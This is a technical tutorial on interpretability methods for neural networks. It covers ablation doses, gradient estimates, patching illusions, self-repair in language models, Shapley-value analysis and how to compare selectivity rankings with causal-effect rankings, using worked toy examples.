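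The scale also shows how large a change an ablation makes. If a unit's activity is 6 on one input and 4 on the other, lowering it from 6 to zero corresponds to k = 3, three times the natural difference. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) placed all ablations on such a scale and found that the responses of later units were close to linear between the two natural values and levelled off beyond them. An effect measured at k = 3 is therefore a poor guide to what the unit does at k = 1.

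### Gradient estimates

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit and every pair of inputs. For the 147,456 neurons in the model that Wilam studied, 1,000 pairs would take about 147 million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with a first-order estimate:

estimated effect of patching on m = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The slope ∂m/∂a is how fast m changes as the unit's activity a changes. One backward pass, which training also uses, computes the slope for every unit.

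The estimate is exact if m is a straight-line function of the unit's activity, but it can fail completely otherwise. For example, if m = max(0, a − 1), with a = 0.5 and a′ = 3, patching raises m from 0 to 2. But the slope at 0.5 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, and the unit would drop to the bottom of the ranking.

Most of the error in gradient estimates may come from a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another. Gradients are thus a good way to screen a large network before patching the highest-ranked units exactly. It's also worth patching a random sample of the low-ranked units, since the screen can miss units like the one above.

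### Total and direct effects in a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, changing one unit's activity at one step can change the activity of every other unit at later steps. An experimenter who zeroes a unit has to decide whether to allow these later changes.

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, measured both total and direct effects. In their "lesion" experiments, they measured the total effect by holding the chosen units at zero at every step and letting the others respond. In their "silencing" experiments, they measured the direct effect by recording a normal run, then feeding the recorded activity to the output step by step with only the chosen units set to zero. They had to silence many more units than they had to lesion before performance fell.

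A network with two units and three time steps shows how the results can differ. Unit K stores the input and unit L copies K one step later:

K(1) = x, K(t+1) = K(t)

L(1) = 0, L(t+1) = K(t)

y = L(3) + 0.2·K(3)

For x = 1, the activities are:

| | Normal run | K at zero, L responds | K at zero, L replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | K = 1, L = 0 | K = 0, L = 0 | K = 0, L = 0 |
| Step 2 | K = 1, L = 1 | K = 0, L = 0 | K = 0, L = 1 |
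| Step 3 | K = 1, L = 1 | K = 0, L = 0 | K = 0, L = 1 |
| Output y | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

The total effect of K is 1.2, of which 0.2 is direct and 1.0 is through L. A researcher who only replayed the recorded activity would conclude that K is a minor unit, although nothing reaches the output without it.

The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. If the readout is instead y = K(3) − 0.8·L(3), L opposes K and the normal output is 0.2. When L can respond, zeroing K also zeroes L, and the output falls to 0, a total effect of 0.2. When L is replayed at its normal value, the output falls to −0.8, a direct effect of 1.0. Researchers use the term self-repair for similar cases in language models, where later components offset a change to an earlier one.

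The effect also depends on when the unit is zeroed. With the original readout, zeroing K only at step 1 or only at step 2 reduces y to 0, because K never recovers. Zeroing it only at step 3 reduces y to 1, because L has already copied K's value.

Lesioning is the right test of whether the network can work without a unit, and replaying is the right one for whether the unit's activity influences the output. However, replaying creates combinations that never occur when this network runs normally, such as K = 0 with L = 1 at step 3.

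In feedforward networks, researchers can make a similar distinction with path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to separate two cases that ordinary patching cannot: a unit that acts only through a later unit, and a unit that acts directly on the output while the later unit boosts or dampens its signal.

### Activity outside the normal range

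An intervention can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. The resulting behavior may have little to do with how the network normally works.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that it is hard to avoid moving activity outside its normal region. Suppose the activities of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1, and one input gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Patching the first unit's activity from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 1) run gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each unit's value is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will move activity out of the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the units. They also measured how far three common methods shift activity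 from normal in real models.

Some of these shifts are harmless, because the later layers don't respond to the direction in which the activity moved. Others produce the expected answer through units that don't normally produce it. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. On inputs from class A, either the first or the second unit is active and the third never is. They then took an input from class B and added the difference between the two classes' average activities. This switched the network's answer to class A by raising the score from 0 to 0.5, but the entire increase came from the third unit.

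As a partial remedy, they trained interventions with a penalty for moving activity away from natural activity with the same values of the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activity closer to normal without making the intervention less accurate. They warn that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### General damage mistaken for a specific role

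A large enough disturbance makes a network worse at most tasks, so a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on a timing task may have no specific role in timing.

General damage can even look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a model in the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a much higher score than the right one, so a patch that just breaks the model will lower the wrong answer's score and seem to help. Suppose the right and wrong answers score 2 and 6 in the corrupted run and 6 and 2 in the clean run. A patch that halves both scores in the corrupted run changes them to 1 and 3. The difference between right and wrong goes from −4 to −2, which counts as a 25% recovery towards the clean value of +4, even though the right answer's score has fallen.

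Researchers can detect this case by looking at each answer's score separately. They can also make equally large changes to randomly chosen units, and test whether changing the original unit affects a task that shouldn't depend on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends patching unrelated states and repeating the test on new families of prompts.

### The patching illusion

The interventions so far have changed units that already existed. When the unit is a direction in activation space, researchers often find it by training, adjusting the direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this method can find a direction that the network does not normally use.

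For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

h(patched) = h + (p′ − p)·v

where p and p′ are the projections of the activity onto v for the two inputs. Their example has three hidden units, with h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃, so the output always equals the input. The third unit transmits x. The first also tracks x but has no connection to the output, so it is disconnected. The second has a strong connection but is always 0, so it is dormant.

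We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the disconnected unit and the dormant one. The projections onto v differ because the disconnected unit's activity differs between the two inputs. The patch therefore adds 2 to each of the first two units, which activates the dormant one. The activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output.

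This can happen in a real model. In GPT-2 Small, the 3,072 neurons in each layer write to a list of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used the task with Mary and John, and trained a direction in one such layer to carry the order of the names. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 0% means no change and more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

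| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% |
| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A trained direction in the list of 768 numbers | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Changing the direction among the neurons had a far larger effect than changing the whole layer that contains it, and most of that effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. The direction in the shared list kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the shared list really carries the signal and that the one among the neurons is an illusion.

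In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label. They apply the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. Part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is also disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The third unit therefore keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test. Wu and colleagues argue that activity naturally varies in directions that don't affect later layers, so a good explanation may involve those directions too.

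The 20% figure depends on whether the remainder is stretched to length 1 before patching. Makelov and colleagues do stretch it, because they patch along the line it spans. The output then reaches 5 and the real carrier passes. This weakens Wu and colleagues' case, though they say that stretching would strengthen it. The illusory direction also passes, because only one combination of hidden units affects this network's output, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the test is any good.

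Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. Patching the trained direction among the neurons changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of trials, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that the measure can exaggerate an effect, because it counts a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%, though the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

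Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the problem with hidden pathways they had added themselves to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They set the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt, then trained directions on tasks such as choosing "he" or "she". For pathways that drive individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches on the "he" or "she" task relied mostly on the hidden pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in the largest model.

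On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far patched activity is from natural activity did worse than guessing at identifying the patches that worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced later neurons to stay within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test worked well unless the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

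In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen had barred from the most obvious directions. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons. So Makelov and colleagues were right that a search can exploit unused pathways, but the low rate for standard methods gives some support to Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common this is. That support is limited because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its normal range.

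The danger is greatest for trained directions, because the search favors any direction that produces the desired effect, regardless of how. Patching a neuron chosen in advance involves no such search, but it can still create unnatural combinations of activations.

### Choosing the measure of behaviour

Accuracy is often the measure people care about most, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If five units each contribute a fifth of the margin by which the correct answer beats the alternatives, removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding important units, and consider accuracy better suited to confirming that a proposed set of units is enough.

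Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's effects on individual classes. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the largest loss on the digit 1. Removing a third lowered it by 44.5 points, and accuracy on 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each. When a unit is selective for a class, the natural measure to compare with its selectivity is the change in accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the other classes shows whether the damage is specific to that class.

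For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measure of effect. A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Components add to logits more or less independently, but their effect on probability depends on the starting logit difference. With two possible answers, increasing the difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the right one from 27% to 73%. An equal increase from 4 to 6 raises that probability from 98.2% to 99.8%.

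When a network controls an agent, changing a unit's activity can alter the agent's behavior without affecting its reward or success. For example, the agent may turn left around an obstacle instead of right and reach the goal just as quickly. Changes in the action itself, such as its steering angle, its timing or the probability of each available move, are a more sensitive measure. The sign of the change is informative, but opposite changes on different trials can average to zero, so the absolute size on each trial is worth recording too.

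An agent's actions also affect its later inputs. Once the altered agent takes a different action, the altered and normal runs receive different inputs, so later differences in behavior reflect both the change to the unit and the different inputs. Comparing the two networks' actions on the same recorded inputs isolates the unit's effect on each decision. Running the altered agent to the end of the task measures how much the change affects task performance.

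## Redundancy, compensation and shared credit

Removing units one at a time can rank them wrongly even when the intervention and the measure of behaviour are both sensible. For example, suppose a network with two units makes a two-way choice, so guessing is right half the time. In an "either" network, one working unit is enough to get every answer right. A "both" network has to guess unless both units work. In an "additive" network, each working unit raises accuracy by 25 percentage points, whether or not the other works.

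| | "Either" network | "Both" network | "Additive" network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy with one unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy with both units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of removing one unit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A researcher who removed each unit of the "either" network separately would conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the network to guessing. In the "both" network, the losses from the two single ablations add up to 1, which is twice what the units contribute together.

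Noising and denoising disagreed in these two situations, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls OR gates and AND gates. According to the paper's analysis, gradient estimates of the noising effect identify none of an OR gate's inputs. When the researchers combined noising and denoising on language models, the OR gates typically joined backup paths for one function, while the AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task required.

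How much an ability depends on single attention heads can change during training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that shortly after a language model acquires an ability, removing one of the heads involved in it leaves a median of 5% of the ability, whereas removing some other head leaves 99% to 102%. Later in training, the ability spreads over redundant copies, and removing single heads no longer reveals which ones are involved.

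### The Shapley value

Game theorists faced a similar problem when they asked how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players who depend on one another. Lloyd Shapley's answer, from the 1950s, was to let the players join one by one, record how much each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. For a network with n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

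The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of units that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are intact. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* points out that each lesion experiment measures v for the units it leaves intact.

Two units can join in only two orders. In the "either" network, a unit that joins first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and a unit that joins second adds nothing, so each unit's value is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. In the "both" network, a unit adds nothing when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, so its value is also (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

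The two values now add up to the 0.5 that the units provide together, so nothing is counted twice. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists adding up to the total as one of four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The others are that interchangeable units get equal values, a unit that never adds anything gets zero, and when two measures are added together, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two measures.

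But the average doesn't show how the units work together. Every unit in the table has a value of 0.25, although removing one lowers performance by 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the network. The problem gets worse with more units. If any one of ten units is enough, only the first unit added raises performance by 0.5. Each unit comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each scores 0.05. If all ten are needed, only the last unit added raises performance by 0.5, and each unit again scores 0.05. We therefore can't tell from ten scores of 0.05 whether the network would still work after losing nine units or fail after losing one.

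For a pair of units, the missing information is the interaction, the same term that separates a unit's noising effect from its denoising effect:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The interaction between two units is negative when they duplicate each other and positive when they depend on each other. In a larger network, it also varies with which other units are working, so it has to be averaged over those possibilities.

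### Sampling orders of removal

Ten units can be restored in 3.6 million different orders, and a hundred units in too many to test. Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis (MSA) therefore samples orders at random. For each order, the researcher silences all the units, restores them one by one and measures performance at each step. Sampling m orders of n units takes about n × m measurements. The average change in performance when a unit is restored is an unbiased estimate of that unit's Shapley value.

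That still takes a lot of computation. Dixit and colleagues used 1,000 orders to score the 256 "experts" of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each token through two of eight alternative subnetworks in every layer. This took just under nine days on one Nvidia A100 processor.

Finding only the highest-ranked units takes less computation than ranking them all. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) looked for the 100 most important of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Concentrating the sampling on filters that might be in the top 100 cut the number of samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000. Zeroing the top 10 filters lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and zeroing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Zeroing 20 random filters had no effect.

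How widely a network spreads the credit depends partly on how people train it. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. When the training penalised large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 did no harm. Without a penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%, five times the chance level, so the remaining neurons evidently carried much of the same ability. (Some researchers have instead trained networks to be less selective, which changes how they share information between units.)

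### A neuron that seemed useless

Single lesions can mislead badly even in a network with only 19 neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved such a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves. Silencing neuron 0 barely changed the score, so single lesions ranked it among the unimportant neurons, but MSA with 1,000 orders ranked it first.

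Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the neuron, along with all eleven of its connections, did no damage.

Fakhar and Hilgetag traced this to a simple arrangement. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself normally inhibits it. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player stops moving. If the researcher also cuts the connection from the input neuron, nothing excites neuron 0 and the score recovers. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which a second lesion undoes the harm of a first, the Sprague effect.

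Cutting only the connection from the input neuron changed little, so single lesions did not reveal its role. MSA gave it a negative value because it does harm whenever the protective connection is missing. This explanation works less well for neuron 0's own first place, because silencing the neuron always removes both connections. The Shapley values helped identify what to examine, but explaining the effect required a closer study of the activity.

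### Faint activity with a large contribution

So far v has been a single score. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues instead define v as the network's output at each moment. Each unit's contribution is then a curve over time, which they can compare with the unit's activity.

They began with 30 sine waves of different sizes and frequencies feeding one artificial neuron. When the neuron only added the waves, each wave's contribution was the wave itself. When it also doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. In the third example, the neuron passed the sum through tanh, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1, and the contributions no longer had the shape of the waves.

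An input's contribution can change with the other inputs even when its own activity stays the same. Suppose a unit outputs the tanh of the sum of two inputs. If both inputs are 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each contributes half of it, 0.48. If the second input is −1 instead, the output is 0 and the first contributes 0.76, because adding it raises the output by 0.76 whether it is added before or after the second.

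Fakhar and colleagues then studied an echo state network with 36 hidden units. In this type of recurrent network, the weights into and among the hidden units keep their random starting values, and only the readout is trained. The network learned to continue the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic signal, by feeding its own output back into the hidden units. The activity of unit 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, almost flat compared with the other units, yet the unit contributed heavily to the output.

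Across the 36 units, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative. Among three units with very similar activity, one had a strongly positive correlation, one had a strongly negative correlation and one had zero correlation. Readout weights explained part of the mismatch. The unit with the largest weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight varied a lot in activity but little in contribution. This pattern held in 50 repeats with different random seeds. A second network, which had 100 hidden units and had to produce waves of a requested frequency, also showed a mismatch between activity and contribution.

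A unit with faint activity can still be well tuned. Even if its activity ranges over less than a hundredth, it can follow the signal perfectly, and a correlation or a decoder on standardised activity would rank it highly. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against judging units by the size or shape of their activity than against measures of selectivity in general. Fakhar and colleagues also retrained the readout after each removal to keep the network stable, so a unit's value is what it adds to a network whose readout has been retrained. They report that retraining did not affect the pattern. The contributions added up exactly to the output, but this doesn't independently confirm the result because Shapley values always do so.

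The fixed hidden layer limits how far the finding generalises. Training changed only the readout weights, so it could not make important hidden units more active or useless ones quieter. It could increase the contribution of a weakly active but helpful unit only by giving it a large readout weight. In an ordinary recurrent network, training changes both the hidden activity and the readout, and a penalty on large weights may discourage this solution.

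In Dixit and colleagues' digit networks with about 50 hidden neurons, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value without a penalty, but adding a penalty made the correlation high. The echo state network proves that a unit's activity in a recurrent network need not reflect its contribution, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in trained networks.

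### Self-repair in language models

In the "either" network the second unit works all the time, but a network may also contain a unit that does little until another one fails. The best-studied examples are in language models.

In one example, GPT-2 Small has to name Mary rather than John. Researchers had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output and eight "backup" heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one on its own. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal activity, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups'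 response does limit the damage.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Later layers of neurons, which normally reduce the logit of the model's top-ranked answer, also reduced it less. Around the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

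This complicated the comparison of rankings. McGrath and colleagues scored each layer by its direct effect and by the total effect of removing it, and in most layers the two scores had little correlation. The total effect was usually smaller, although one might expect removing a layer to do extra damage in later layers. They also ruled out a popular explanation for backups, that silencing random parts of a network during training could teach it to cope with losses, because this model was not trained that way.

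Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had positive self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

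Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms that compensate for a removed head, and neither requires a dedicated backup unit. The first is normalisation. Before scoring tokens, the model divides its running list of numbers by a measure of their overall magnitude. Removing a head usually reduces that magnitude, so the division magnifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

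The second is a neuron that partly cancels the head's effect on the logit. As with the toy unit L, which opposed K, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct effect. In real models, a few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but the neurons involved varied between prompts.

Self-repair isn't universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models use to tell living things from objects and then repeated the search that had found them. The second search found no strong, compact backup in any model, but it would have missed compensation spread thinly over many components.

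Rushing and Nanda consider the practical danger moderate. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they will often stay near the top of the ranking even if their importance is greatly underestimated. Components near the cut-off are more likely to fall on the wrong side of it.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair is mostly a response that was already present before the ablation. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the unit and without it, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when the unit is removed or always responds in proportion to the unit's signal. To distinguish the two, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps.

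Their models judged whether a statement was true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. The dose λ is a relabelling of the scale k from graded scaling, which runs from 0 at the neuron's activity on the statement to 1 at its activity on the partner:

λ = 1 − 2k

so λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neuron takes its partner's value. The dose of a zero or mean ablation differs from pair to pair, and it can become very large when the two activities are close together. This may be one reason why self-repair looks so noisy.

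At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict. They did this by swapping the later unit's activity for its value on the partner statement, with the earlier neuron dosed there too, and recording how far the correct verdict's lead fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the result was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the later unit's support at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly that support depends on the earlier neuron's signal. If own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, then E = −1 in the normal run, so the unit works against the correct verdict. Its support is 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2 at λ = −1. The unit follows the same rule throughout, but someone who saw only the values −1 and 2 would think that a harmful unit had turned into a backup.

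Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, including single neurons and directions, in versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of these units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights (negative γ), which give more support as the earlier signal weakens, and 16 were relays (positive γ), which give less. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

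The earlier signal came from one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Setting them to their partner's values removed 53% to 57% of the correct verdict's lead. This swap reverses the neurons' signal instead of just deleting it, so neurons that carried the whole verdict would turn the lead into an equally large deficit, a removal of 200%. The models still favoured the correct verdict on average after the swap, so other components also carried much of the information.

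Selectivity and causal effect agreed here. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because their activity separated true from false statements most sharply, and the interventions then confirmed that they support the verdict. The words a unit promotes were a much weaker clue to its role. A search of the weights alone for units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity found the same neurons, but also many units that had no effect on the verdict in the normal run or opposed it.

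Ahmad and colleagues returned to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small to connect their result with the earlier findings. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This need not contradict Gong and colleagues' findings, because a head that already helps a little, and helps more as other heads weaken, also has a negative slope. Gong and colleagues saw the backups' response grow as they removed more of the main heads.

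This evidence does not establish that self-repair has a single explanation. It comes mainly from one true-or-false task, in which the model answers at one position in the text. The later units came from a list chosen for their recognisable words, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. The straight-line fit also fails outside the natural range, where many ordinary ablations fall. The role of normalisation is unsettled too. It explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's work would suggest.

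### Testing units together

The simplest safeguard is to rank the units, ablate the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and plot the loss at each size next to the loss from random groups of the same size. If removing any single unit does no harm but removing the top ten makes performance collapse, and removing ten random units does no harm, the top units probably share a function. The same test is also useful from the bottom of the ranking. In Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues found that removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved the model's score on school mathematics problems, while removing the lowest 70 lowered it by 14%.

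Units with similar tuning may carry the same information, so they are natural candidates for removal as a group. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a network uses its time-selective units should remove them all at once as well as one by one.

Testing units in pairs shows whether two units duplicate or depend on each other. A hundred units make 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but the 147,456 neurons in the model that Wilam studied make almost 11 billion. Pair tests also miss redundancy among three or more units, because if any one of three units is enough, removing two of them does not affect performance.

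Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this computation. They remove a set of units known to matter, measure every remaining unit's effect again, and rank the units by how much their effect has grown. This takes two ablations per unit, one with the known set present and one without it. In GPT-2 Small, the ranking separated the eight backup heads from the others with a score of 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, gave only 0.40, so the growth was specific to the original set. Across four kinds of mechanism, though, the ranking's correlation with a separate measure of repair averaged only 0.12, so the method is better for suggesting candidates than for ranking them.

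Researchers should report both single and joint effects, along with the dose where they can calculate it. In the "either" network, removing one unit alone does not lower performance, but removing both lowers it by 0.5. These two results together describe the network completely, while one of them alone, or a Shapley value of 0.25, does not.

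## Comparing the two rankings and explaining a mismatch

A researcher who wants to know whether a network's selective units are also the ones that matter can compare the two rankings in five steps:

1. Split the data into three parts.
2. Rank the units by selectivity on one part.
3. Rank them by causal effect on another part, using a stated intervention and measure of behaviour.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the lists and the overlap between their top k units.
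5. On the third part, ablate four groups of equal size: units near the top of both lists, units near the top of the selectivity list only, units near the top of the causal list only, and random units.

Each ranking needs its own data because a few unusual inputs could otherwise push the same unit up both lists.

### Rank correlation and overlap

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

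Here N is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. Because ρ is computed over the whole list, it may not reflect how well the rankings agree at the top. If two rankings of 512 units are identical except that the 20 most selective units come last in the causal ranking, ρ is still 0.77, although the two top-20 lists have no unit in common. If instead the top 20 are the same and the other 492 units are in unrelated orders, ρ is only about 0.11.

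The overlap of the top k units has to be compared with chance. If the rankings are unrelated, each of the k most selective units has a probability of k/N of being in the causal top k, so the expected overlap is

k × k/N = k²/N

With 512 units and the top 20 of each list, two unrelated lists share 400/512 ≈ 0.78 units on average. They share none 44% of the time, three or more about 4% of the time, and five or more about once in 1,700 times.

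An overlap of five, 6.4 times the chance level, would therefore be strong evidence that selectivity and causal effect are related. But 15 of the 20 most selective units would still be missing from the causal list, so selectivity would be a poor way to find the units with the largest causal effects. The same pattern can occur in real models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared two top-200 lists of learned features and found that the overlap was nine times the chance level, yet 89% of each list was missing from the other.

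Noise also limits the overlap between the two rankings. Computing each ranking twice, on separate halves of its data, helps show how noisy it is. If the causal rankings from the two halves share only 12 of their top 20 units, a modest overlap with the selectivity ranking may be due to noise.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of weights in a language model, each of which computes one number in a layer. Ranking by mean activity gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (ρ = 0.994), but zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to about 140,000. A gradient-based ranking was slightly less stable (ρ = 0.965), yet zeroing its lowest 30% gave a perplexity of only 98.

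### Ablating the four groups

If the two lists share five units, there are four groups of five: the shared units, the five highest-ranked others from the selectivity list, the five highest-ranked others from the causal list, and five drawn at random. The most informative comparison is between the selective-only group and the random group. If ablating each group does equal damage, selectivity is a poor guide to importance beyond the few shared units. If ablating the selective-only group does more damage, selectivity has identified important units that the single-unit causal ranking missed, perhaps because they are redundant.

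Tiwari and colleagues ran most of this test on a language model that judged statements true or false. Using half of the statements, they ranked sparse-autoencoder features once by how closely they matched a truth probe and once by the gradient of the model's answer. They then ablated groups of features on the other half. Ablating the features that ranked high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for those that ranked high only in the probe ranking and 1.0% for random features. The probe-only features therefore affected the model's answers, though less than the shared ones did.

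The gradient list was a weak substitute for a causal one. In a separate comparison, the top 16 features on the gradient list changed 5.4% of answers, while the shared group of 16 changed 12.1%.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend a more demanding prediction than that some selective neurons exist, since such neurons might exist whether or not the network needs them. If selectivity for curves matters, ablating a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies on directions that combine many neurons, in which case removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

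### Matched controls

Random units are a fair control only if they resemble the chosen ones in other respects. Three differences are particularly likely to matter:

- **Layer.** A change in an early layer passes through more later layers than a change in a late one.
- **Mean activity.** Setting a unit to zero is a larger change if its activity is usually 5 than if it is usually 0.1.
- **Weight norm.** This is the square root of the sum of a unit's squared outgoing weights. For the same change in activity, a unit with a larger norm disturbs the next layer more.

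For each chosen unit, the researcher can draw a random unit from the same layer with similar mean activity and weight norm. Repeating this many times gives a range of effects to compare with the effect of the chosen group. A comparison with unmatched random units is also worth reporting, because training may give useful units large weights. Matching for weight norm would then remove part of the difference that the researcher wants to explain.

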